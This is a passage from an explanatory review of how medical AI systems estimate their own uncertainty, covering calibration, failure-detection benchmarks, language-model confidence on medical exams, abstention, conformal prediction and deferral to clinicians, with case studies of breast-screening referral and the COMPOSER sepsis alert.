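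The Laplace approximation gets a similar effect from a single trained network. It replaces the trained weights with a bell-shaped distribution centered on them, then averages predictions over that distribution. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights would barely worsen the fit to the training data, and narrow where it would worsen the fit a lot. For example, a logit of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance of sepsis. If the uncertainty in the weights gives a patient's logit of 3 a standard deviation of 2, averaging lowers the predicted chance to about 87%.

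TrustScore uses distances between the network's internal features instead of its output probabilities. It divides the distance from the new case to the nearest training case of any other class by the distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class. If a model classifies an X-ray as pneumonia, and the nearest pneumonia image is 4 units away but the nearest healthy one is only 2, the score is 0.5, which suggests an error.

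ConfidNet is a separate network that predicts whether the main model is correct. Its training target is the probability that the main model gave to the true class. If the main model gave a patient with sepsis a 10% chance of sepsis, the target is 0.1, even though the model was 90% confident in its answer of no sepsis. A good model makes few errors on its own training data, so ConfidNet has few errors to learn from.

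### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers often measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and makes another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its ECE is (0.10 + 0) / 2 = 0.05.

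A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's confidence can be used to detect its errors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, demonstrate this with two imaginary models that give the same answers, half of them right. Model 1's confidence in each answer is the true probability *x* that the answer is right, with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model 2's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1*x*, which ranks the answers in the same order but never falls below 90%. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, model 1 had an ECE of 0.02. Model 2's was 0.45, because its average confidence was about 95% and its accuracy about 50%.

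But the two models ranked the cases by confidence in exactly the same order. The AUROC for failure detection, which is the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.82 for both. A hospital rechecking the least certain tenth of cases would recheck the same patients with either model. Since model 1's confidence already matches the true probability that its prediction is right, no other score based on the same information could do noticeably better than 0.82.

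A model can also be perfectly calibrated and useless for ranking. If 5% of patients have sepsis and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, its 95% confidence in "no sepsis" matches its accuracy. The model is equally confident for every patient, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for poor calibration. Developers divide all the logits by one number, *T*, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out records. A *T* above 1 lowers every confidence. The scaling doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

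Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling also leaves failure detection unchanged. This is exactly true for two classes, where confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more classes, the ranking of patients by confidence can change. Suppose patient A has logits of 9, 8 and 0 and patient B has logits of 2, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, but at *T* = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.58, so A now ranks above B. Temperature scaling still can't add information, so a wrong prediction with the same logits as a right one will have the same confidence at every temperature.

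### Benchmarks of image classifiers

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores, including all those above, on six sets of medical images, ranging from kidney cells at 28 × 28 pixels to retinal photographs at 512 × 512. No score consistently beat the softmax probability. Ensembles were more accurate than single classifiers (92.1% against 90.2% on abdominal CT, for example), but their confidence scores didn't consistently separate wrong predictions from correct ones any better. TrustScore did badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays because the classes overlapped in the network's features, which made the nearest training case a poor guide.

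Every classifier was trained with dropout, including the one that produced the softmax score, which is one reason to believe the result. Some earlier comparisons trained the softmax model without dropout, which may have made dropout sampling look better than it was.

The AUROC for finding errors was above 0.75 on every data set, clearly better than chance but not good enough to rely on. Suppose a classifier misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that flags 20% of the correct predictions catches about 55% of the errors. Radiologists would recheck about 235 scans, and about 45 errors would remain among the scans they didn't recheck.

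In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022), Jaeger and colleagues widened the comparison beyond ordinary errors to include failures caused by corrupted images, new subtypes of a known class and data from new sources. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, cite this evaluation and one other for the conclusion that elaborate methods rarely beat simple scores from a single run of the model.

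Newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. Kalita and Singh also cite a large benchmark of medical image classifiers under realistic distribution shifts (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026 preprint), in which no single score was best across settings. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes a similar result for a model that handles both images and text. When researchers moved the model from one chest X-ray collection to another, simple uncertainty scores from a single model worked better than an ensemble.

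Kalita and Singh tested the popular idea that a prediction is more trustworthy if small changes to the image barely affect it. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a slight rotation or blur, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. Across 201 evaluations, mostly on everyday pictures, this consistency score was on average worse than softmax at finding errors in every family of models. For one large group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower than softmax's, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

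They also give a mathematical reason. Let *γ* be the winning logit's lead over the runner-up, and let Δ be the change that the alteration makes to the logits. The label can flip only if

*γ* ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change. With a lead of 4, a change of length 2 can't flip the label, since √2 × 2 is about 2.8. Whether a prediction survives thus depends largely on a lead that the softmax probability already reflects. Among images with similar leads, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than guessing.

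Consistency did help when something had distorted the model's confidence. When the researchers deliberately altered pictures to fool the classifier, consistency separated the altered pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax. But the gain on noisy pictures didn't carry over to kinds of shift that were new to the system, where a hospital would most want it.

### When the output is an outline

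A segmentation model outlines a structure, such as a tumour, by labelling every pixel of a scan. Researchers usually grade the outline with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both outlines, the score is 120 / 180 = 0.67.

In segmentation, too, an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out that when a hospital installs a model from elsewhere, all the hospital's scans are technically OOD, but the model may fail on only some of them. A model can also fail on familiar scans. For kidney tumours, Zenk and colleagues drew the training and test scans at random from the same collection and still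 found enough difficult cases to test failure detection. Most of their other test sets included a shift, such as heart scans from manufacturers missing from the training data.

Because a scan can contain millions of pixels, the program has to turn a map of pixel confidences into one number. A plain average makes confidence too low for large structures, because pixels along an edge are uncertain even when the outline is good, and a larger structure has a longer edge. The method that did best in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark compares five networks' outlines of the structure instead of using pixel confidences. The program calculates the Dice score for each of the ten possible pairs of outlines, and the average score is the confidence.

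This success is compatible with Bernhardt and colleagues' finding about ensembles because the two benchmarks used different measures. Bernhardt and colleagues measured ranking alone, since an ensemble makes fewer errors and could otherwise score higher through accuracy alone. Zenk and colleagues, following Jaeger and colleagues, used a measure that also rewards better outlines, because a hospital uses the model and its confidence score together. Both choices are reasonable, but part of the ensemble's advantage over a single network in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark may come from better outlines.

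Checking whether networks agree will not reveal a tumour that they all miss, and missing a tumour can be worse for the patient than outlining it badly. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests failure detection on CT and MRI scans from outside the training data. It counts a structure that the model misses entirely as an undetectable failure, because there is no outlined region to score.

Confidence also becomes less informative as image quality falls. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), heavy noise, blur and a loss of resolution cut the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186. The AUROC of the uncertainty score fell less, from 0.765 to 0.655, but the score was of limited practical use because most pixels were wrong and it couldn't reliably pick out the correct ones.

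### Language models that answer medical questions

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it produced, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Researchers can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and use the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.8.

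*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The table shows five of them. The last two columns give the share of answers that were correct above and below the token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

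| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Correct above threshold | Correct below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

The models' stated confidence was typically above 80 out of 100, whether their answers were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also too high, and GPT-4o's best threshold rounded to 100%. But when an answer was wrong, the model had often assigned some probability to the other options, so ranking answers by token probability was useful despite the poor calibration. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this study as evidence that neither stated confidence nor token probability is a good indicator of whether a medical model is correct. The table supports this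 for stated confidence but not for the larger models' token probabilities.

On examination questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smallest Llama model. Bentegeac and colleagues couldn't include Claude or Gemini because their providers didn't release token probabilities at the time. The method also works better for a single-letter answer than for a written diagnosis, which a model can word in many ways. Token probability is also not a patient's risk of disease, as Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*.

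The confidence that newer models report is better calibrated, at least on examination questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average ECE of 0.060 with 88.6% of answers correct, GPT-5 had 0.063 with 91.1%, and Gemini 2.5 had 0.094 with 90.4%. GPT-4o, the only one of the six that Bentegeac and colleagues also tested, had the highest ECE, 0.127. Averaged over the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

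These figures don't show whether the models' stated confidence can help identify their errors, because Boie and colleagues measured calibration, not whether confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 91% of the time and always states 91% confidence has an ECE of zero over the whole test, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 9% of answers that are wrong. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above zero by chance.

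Results on medical images are much worse. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) audited models that answer questions about brain MRI scans and found that between 33% and 46% of all answers were both wrong and highly confident. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, also had the highest average confidence when wrong, at 0.968. Every model scored close to chance on questions about which side of the brain an abnormality was on. Training can greatly improve calibration, though. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach a model to state its confidence in its reports. The ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034, and report quality stayed about the same.

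Agreement between a model's repeated answers can be used to estimate its confidence without access to token probabilities. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites earlier work in which this method outperformed others in medicine. When the researchers tried it on difficult clinical problems, however, even the strongest models they tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident. They often repeated the same wrong answer, and comparing answers cannot reveal an error that stays the same.

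### Confident errors from shortcuts and wrong labels

Some errors come with high confidence because the model learned them from its training data. Kalita and Singh measured a fairly mild case on retinal scans. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, accounted for 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognized only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers were as stable under small changes to the image as its other answers. Because the researchers knew how the prevalence had changed, they could adjust the outputs of all their retinal models for it, which raised the average share of drusen cases recognized from 14% to 53%.

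A shortcut is harder to correct. Suppose the invented sepsis alert has learned to associate antibiotic orders with sepsis. A man without sepsis has an open fracture. He receives antibiotics to prevent infection, and pain has raised his heart rate. The alert gives him a very high softmax probability of sepsis. The networks in an ensemble probably agree, because they were all trained on the same records. Dropout sampling and the Laplace approximation only produce variations of one network, which relies on the same shortcut. TrustScore may find that the most similar past patients did have sepsis, and a ConfidNet will have learned that the alert is usually right when there is an antibiotic order.

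*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) offers one explanation for why softmax misses confident failures. A network's last layer reduces its many internal features to one logit per class, so two patients with different features can end up with the same confidence. A score that uses the features directly could tell these patients apart, but it can't expose an error if the features lack the relevant information, for example because the alert never learned to represent a fracture.

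Wrong labels can also hide a model's errors during evaluation. Suppose a certain pattern of readings always means sepsis, but hospital coders record 90 of every 100 patients with that pattern as having only a urinary infection. The model learns to give these patients a 10% risk of sepsis, so it predicts "no sepsis" with 90% confidence. According to the hospital's records, it is right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but it is actually wrong about every one of these patients. A larger test set with the same coding would give the same result, and a network trained to predict correctness would learn to rate these predictions as likely to be correct. To find the error, clinicians would have to review the charts of patients for whom the model made confident predictions, without relying on the recorded diagnosis.

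## Withholding a prediction and referring the patient to a clinician

The usual response to a low confidence score is abstention, which means withholding the prediction, most often so that a clinician decides without it. The program shows a prediction only when its confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers the error rate among the predictions clinicians see, but leaves more patients without a prediction. Coverage is the share of cases in which the program shows a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and its 200 least confident predictions contain 60 of them. If the hospital withholds those 200, coverage falls to 80% and selective risk falls from 10% to 40/800, or 5%. Withholding 200 predictions at random would remove only about 20 errors and leave the error rate at about 10%,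 so the improvement comes entirely from ranking the predictions by confidence. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

When a disease is rare, a low selective risk can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the program withholds 200 predictions, including those for 45 of the 50. If it predicts "no sepsis" for the other 800 patients, it makes 5 errors, a selective risk of 0.6%, but identifies no one with sepsis. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy is often a poor measure when one class is much rarer than the other, so an evaluation of abstention should allow other ways of counting errors.

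*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes two ways to decide when a model should abstain. A hospital can set a target, such as an error rate below 5%, or it can assign a penalty to abstention and compare it with the penalty for an error. For the invented sepsis alert, suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alert and 0.5 for a clinician's review. For a patient with sepsis risk *p*, the average penalty is 10*p* for staying silent, 1 − *p* for alerting and 0.5 for abstaining. Abstaining therefore has the lowest average penalty when the risk is between 5% and 50%. At 20%, for example, the three penalties are 2, 0.8 and 0.5. The calculation only works if the predicted risks are calibrated.

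### Summary measures for abstention

Researchers usually compare confidence scores using a single number that covers all thresholds, most commonly the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. At low coverage the program shows only a handful of predictions, so a single error greatly increases the selective risk.

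An example with ten predictions, one of them wrong, shows this. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, the selective risk is 1 when the program shows one prediction, 1/2 when it shows two, and so on down to 1/10 when it shows all ten, for an average of 0.29. If the wrong prediction ranks second, the average drops to 0.19. Moving it from ninth to tenth, also one place, only lowers the average from 0.021 to 0.010.

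Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors that get through by all cases, including the withheld ones. In the example with 1,000 cases, this generalized risk is 40/1,000, or 4%. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors across thresholds. It depends only on the model's accuracy *a* and on the AUROC for failure detection:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

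With an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.80, the result is 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023. Random confidence scores would give 0.05, and a perfect ranking would give 0.005.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image collections, the new measure changed the top three on five of them. On one set of everyday pictures, dropout sampling had ranked higher by AURC than a network trained with an option to abstain, although that network was more accurate and ranked its errors better. A few confident errors among the network's 446 had inflated its AURC, and the pictures involved were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A hospital may have good reason to fear confident errors most, but the AURC's weights come from a shrinking denominator, not an estimate of harm. Selective risk is still the right figure for a clinician who sees a prediction on the screen and wants to know how often such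 predictions are wrong at the hospital's threshold.

### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold by itself guarantees nothing about new patients. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. The split version works as follows, with a 10% error target:

1. The developers set aside 99 past patients, the calibration cases, whom they did not use to train the model.
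2. For each one, they calculate a nonconformity score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new patient, the program keeps every label whose score is at most 0.65, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

A patient with a 45% risk of sepsis gets both labels, since "sepsis" has a probability of 0.45 and "no sepsis" 0.55. A patient at 20% gets only "no sepsis", and one at 70% gets only "sepsis". If the 90th score had been 0.30, the program would have required a probability of at least 0.70 for each label, and the patient at 45% would have received an empty set.

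The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are equally likely to have come in any order. If that holds, the score of the new patient's true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score. The set therefore contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. For *n* calibration cases and an error target *α*, the developers use the calibration score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

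In this field, "coverage" has another meaning, the share of patients whose set of predicted labels contains the true label. A hospital could show only the sets with one label and refer all other patients to a clinician, but the 90% coverage doesn't apply to the single-label sets alone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients get both possible labels and the other 700 get one. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so if 100 sets miss the true label, all 100 are among the 700 single-label sets, which gives those sets an error rate of about 14%.

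Exchangeability fails when new patients differ systematically from the calibration cases, for instance after a distribution shift. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* uses conformal prediction to sort patients with sepsis by their likely course, and describes the method as mathematically guaranteed for unknown samples that differ from the training data. The guarantee holds only for new patients from the same population. Kompa and colleagues warn that conformal prediction is not generally robust to shift, although they cite an extension by Barber and colleagues that covers covariate shift.

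Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all patients. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of patients in nine-tenths of the population but only 45% in the remaining tenth, the overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Kompa and colleagues compare this to giving a patient the average five-year survival for a cancer instead of a figure based on their own features. No method can guarantee 90% for every patient without further assumptions about the data.

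A guarantee that holds only on average can be nearly worthless for a rare disease. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a program that always returned "no sepsis" would meet the 90% target. One remedy is to calibrate each label separately, so that the guarantee holds among patients with sepsis and among patients without it. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* does this for three outcomes: rapid death, persistent illness and recovery. Separate calibration takes more data, though. The invented emergency department would need the records of about 2,000 visits to collect 99 calibration cases with sepsis.

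### Learning to defer

The 5% error rate in the first example leaves out the 200 patients whose predictions the program withheld. If clinicians misjudge 50 of them, the hospital ends up with 90 errors instead of 100. If they misjudge 70, it ends up with 110, which is more than it would have had without abstention. This could easily happen, because patients who are hard for the model may also be hard for clinicians.

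Learning to defer takes the clinicians' accuracy into account. A simple version groups past cases by the model's score and compares the model with the clinicians in each group. Suppose that for scores between 40 and 60 the model was right in 70% of cases and clinicians in 65%, while for scores between 80 and 90 the model was right in 90% and clinicians in 97%. A confidence threshold would refer the first group to clinicians and leave the second to the model, but the hospital would make fewer errors by doing the opposite. The rule depends on the clinicians whose decisions it was fitted to, so a hospital with less experienced staff would need to refit it.

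CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, learns when to use a diagnostic model's reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% in one scenario on a large set of UK mammograms, but calls the medical settings hypothetical. The developers used stored images and past readings, so the result doesn't show how radiologists would act if they knew which cases the system had left to them.

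### Decision referral in breast screening

Researchers have tested a simpler form of referral in routine breast screening. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a conference reviews any that either of them finds suspicious. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system with two thresholds. The program marks an exam as normal if its score is below the lower threshold. If the score is above the upper threshold and the radiologist has judged the exam normal, a warning called the safety net appears. The radiologist reads exams with scores between the thresholds without seeing the program's prediction.

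The model was developed on mammograms from six screening sites and tested on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other sites. The last row of the table gives results for a less cautious threshold for marking exams as normal and a stricter threshold for the safety net.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly marked normal by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
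| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, other thresholds | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The program was worse than a radiologist when it classified every exam, but it improved both sensitivity and specificity when it decided only the cases in which it was confident. However, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, right or wrong. They also included only cancers that screening had found, so the sensitivities exclude tumours that both readers missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work.

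Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed a later version of the system in use at 12 German sites. For 260,739 of the 461,818 women, at least one radiologist used the program. After adjustment for the pair of radiologists and the program's prediction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The rate of women called back for more tests was similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the program and 38.3 without it. The safety net contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses.

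This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the program, so the groups may differ in ways that the adjustment missed. Radiologists also still read the exams marked normal, and in the program's group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such exams. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read those exams, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. The results may not carry over to the United States, where a single radiologist reads each exam, women attend screening every year and the images are three-dimensional (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*).

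### COMPOSER, a sepsis alert that abstains

COMPOSER (Conformal Multidimensional Prediction of Sepsis Risk) is a sepsis alert from the University of California San Diego, designed to withhold some predictions. It processes each patient's record once an hour, according to *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021).

The program first reduces the influence of old readings. After the readings are standardised so that the average is 0, it multiplies each one by a factor that falls from 1 for a fresh measurement towards 0 for an old one. Training sets how fast the factor falls separately for each kind of measurement. At the starting setting, the factor for a day-old reading is 0.54. A neural network then compresses the readings into a shorter list of numbers.

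Next, the program compares this list with two reference sets from past records, one of hours with sepsis and one of hours without. For each set, it calculates a *p*-value, the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new hour. If both *p*-values are 0.05 or less, COMPOSER labels the hour indeterminate and gives no score. For example, if each set contains 1,000 examples, and 30 septic and 12 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new hour, the *p*-values are 0.03 and 0.012, and the hour is indeterminate. If 80 septic examples are at least as unusual, the *p*-value for that set is 0.08, and the program goes on to calculate a sepsis risk.

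COMPOSER abstains when a patient looks unlike its reference examples, rather than when the predicted risk is close to the alert threshold. Shashikumar and colleagues selected those examples by how many readings were missing and how badly the model had predicted them, not at random, so an indeterminate label may also mean that the prediction is likely to be wrong. This selection breaks exchangeability, which probably helps explain why the program rejected more than the nominal 5% of hours. It rejected 6.5% to 9.9% of septic hours and 13.6% to 16.1% of non-septic hours in emergency departments, and about 13% and 26% in intensive care.

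The development study covered 515,720 patients in six groups from emergency departments and intensive-care units at two US academic centers. COMPOSER's AUROC ranged from 0.925 to 0.953. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours rejected. In the emergency department of the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.038 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.172 for a plain neural network with the same inputs. For 20 patients, that is about one false alarm every 80 minutes instead of three or four an hour.

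It is hard to say how much of this comes from abstention, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's treatment of old readings. The positive predictive value barely differed (13.4% against 13.0%), which is hard to reconcile with 78% fewer false alarms unless true alarms also fell steeply or the two measures count alarms differently. The comparison with Epic's alert at the San Diego hospital was mixed. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, false alarm rates were nearly equal (0.047 and 0.050), and Epic's alert had the higher positive predictive value (35.9% against 20.8%), but COMPOSER gave earlier warning, a median of 2.1 hours before the antibiotic order compared with 0.6.

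### COMPOSER in use

The alert went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, a message warned of severe sepsis and listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month, and nurses chose to notify a doctor in over half of cases.

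*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the model's alert was launched with 1,152 from the 145 days after. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model of earlier trends, which adjusted for season, illness severity and other factors, predicted 11.4% without the alert. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) is the much-cited 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths.

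Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the before-and-after difference was only 0.8 percentage points. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen, which is plausible because the later period was mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. No department went without the alert during the same months, and patients were not assigned at random. Random assignment was also missing for TREWS, another sepsis alert with a reported fall in deaths.

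This design can't isolate the effect of abstention. The hospital introduced the score, the message, the nurses' training and a quick way to contact doctors together, so any of them could have saved lives. More patients than predicted received the full set of recommended early treatments (53.4% against 48.4%), which is consistent with a real effect. But to measure what the indeterminate label contributes, a trial would have to compare COMPOSER with a version that scores every patient. Fewer false alarms should mainly benefit patients without sepsis, whom Boussina and colleagues left out, so the trial would have to follow them too.

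*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that looks for more information when the risk score is uncertain. Scores above 0.75 still trigger an alert directly. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculator uses these signs to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it, including heart failure and pulmonary embolism. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4%.

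In a test on 754 emergency visits, the positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the rules for counting alerts favoured the new system. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. An alert for a patient with heart failure would not count as false if sepsis ranked third, for example. The test also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivity leaves out cases of sepsis that never reached that score. Nurses saw none of the system's alerts, so the test provides no evidence about patients' outcomes.

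### The costs of withholding

Patients whose predictions are withheld still need care. If a hospital withholds 20% of predictions in a department with 10,000 visits, clinicians must assess 2,000 patients without the model's help. This may add little work if they would have examined those patients anyway, as in most emergency departments. In breast screening, where the model is used partly to save reading time, each referral reduces the time saved.

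Clinicians may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance. Boussina and colleagues don't describe any message for indeterminate hours at San Diego, so a nurse presumably saw the same screen whether the program had rated a patient low-risk or could not assess them. In the development paper, Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat these two groups of patients differently. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the message can recommend a specific action, such as another laboratory test. Kompa and colleagues point out that a model can abstain without hiding its output. The screen could show the score with a warning that a clinician should look again.

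The German screening data suggest that marking an exam as normal may lead some radiologists to read it less carefully, even when they look at every image. Radiologists who used the program spent a median of 16 seconds on exams marked normal and 30 seconds on unmarked ones, though normal exams are probably also easier to read. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams marked normal, compared with 2.3 per 10,000 such exams in the comparison group, where radiologists couldn't see the mark. This difference is consistent with less careful reading, but it could have other causes, because the rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers and radiologists chose when to use the program.

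Abstention can also raise a model's error rate for some patients while lowering its overall error rate. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients in the first example belong to a minority group in which the model is overconfident and makes 20 errors. The threshold withholds 20 of their predictions but removes only 2 errors, so their error rate rises from 20% to 22.5% (18 of 80). Among the other 900 patients, it withholds 180 predictions and removes 58 of 80 errors, which cuts their error rate from 8.9% to 3.1%, so the overall rate is still 5%.

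A system may withhold predictions more often for some groups of patients, because they are rare in the training data or have had fewer tests. A detector that rejects records with missing results could abstain most often for patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, who are the patients an early alert is meant to help. In breast screening the evidence is fairly reassuring. Leibig and colleagues found no significant fall in sensitivity for any breast density, tumour size, screening site or equipment maker they examined. Eisemann and colleagues found higher detection rates in both age groups and at both levels of breast density. Their subgroup analyses did not cover ethnicity or income, however, and COMPOSER's rejection rates are broken down only by unit and by whether patients had sepsis. A hospital would need to measure both coverage and error rate in each group it serves.

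## Detecting that a model has become less accurate before outcomes are known

To detect that a model is becoming less accurate, a hospital has to monitor it across many patients over time, even if it already refers every doubtful case to a clinician. Once outcomes are labelled, staff can compare the model's monthly error rate with its error rate in validation, but the labels arrive late. The hypothetical sepsis alert produces a new score every 15 minutes, while a reviewer may need weeks to go through the charts and decide who had sepsis. Checking a prediction of death within 14 days can take the full 14 days. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs of declining accuracy in the model's inputs and outputs.

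### Tests for a change in the patients

A two-sample test compares a recent batch of patients with a batch from the training period. It gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same population. A single variable, such as age, is usually compared with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test calculates the share of each batch at or below every age, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If the population hasn't changed, the gap between two batches of *n* patients exceeds 1.36 × √(2/*n*) in about 5% of comparisons. This cutoff is 0.19 for batches of 100 and 0.019 for batches of 10,000.

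A switch of lactate units is easy to detect in a batch of patients because nearly all of them have values that used to be rare. The gap is therefore close to 1, and 20 patients are enough to trigger the alarm.

If a hospital tests 40 independent readings at the 5% level, it has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, so it needs a stricter cutoff for each. Separate tests also miss changes in how readings vary together, but other tests can compare all the readings at once. In a classifier two-sample test, a second model is trained to tell old records from new ones. If it succeeds on records it wasn't trained on, the batches differ. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity of patients within each batch with the average similarity across batches. Black-box shift detection compares the clinical model's outputs instead of its inputs, so it doesn't detect input changes that leave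 those outputs the same.

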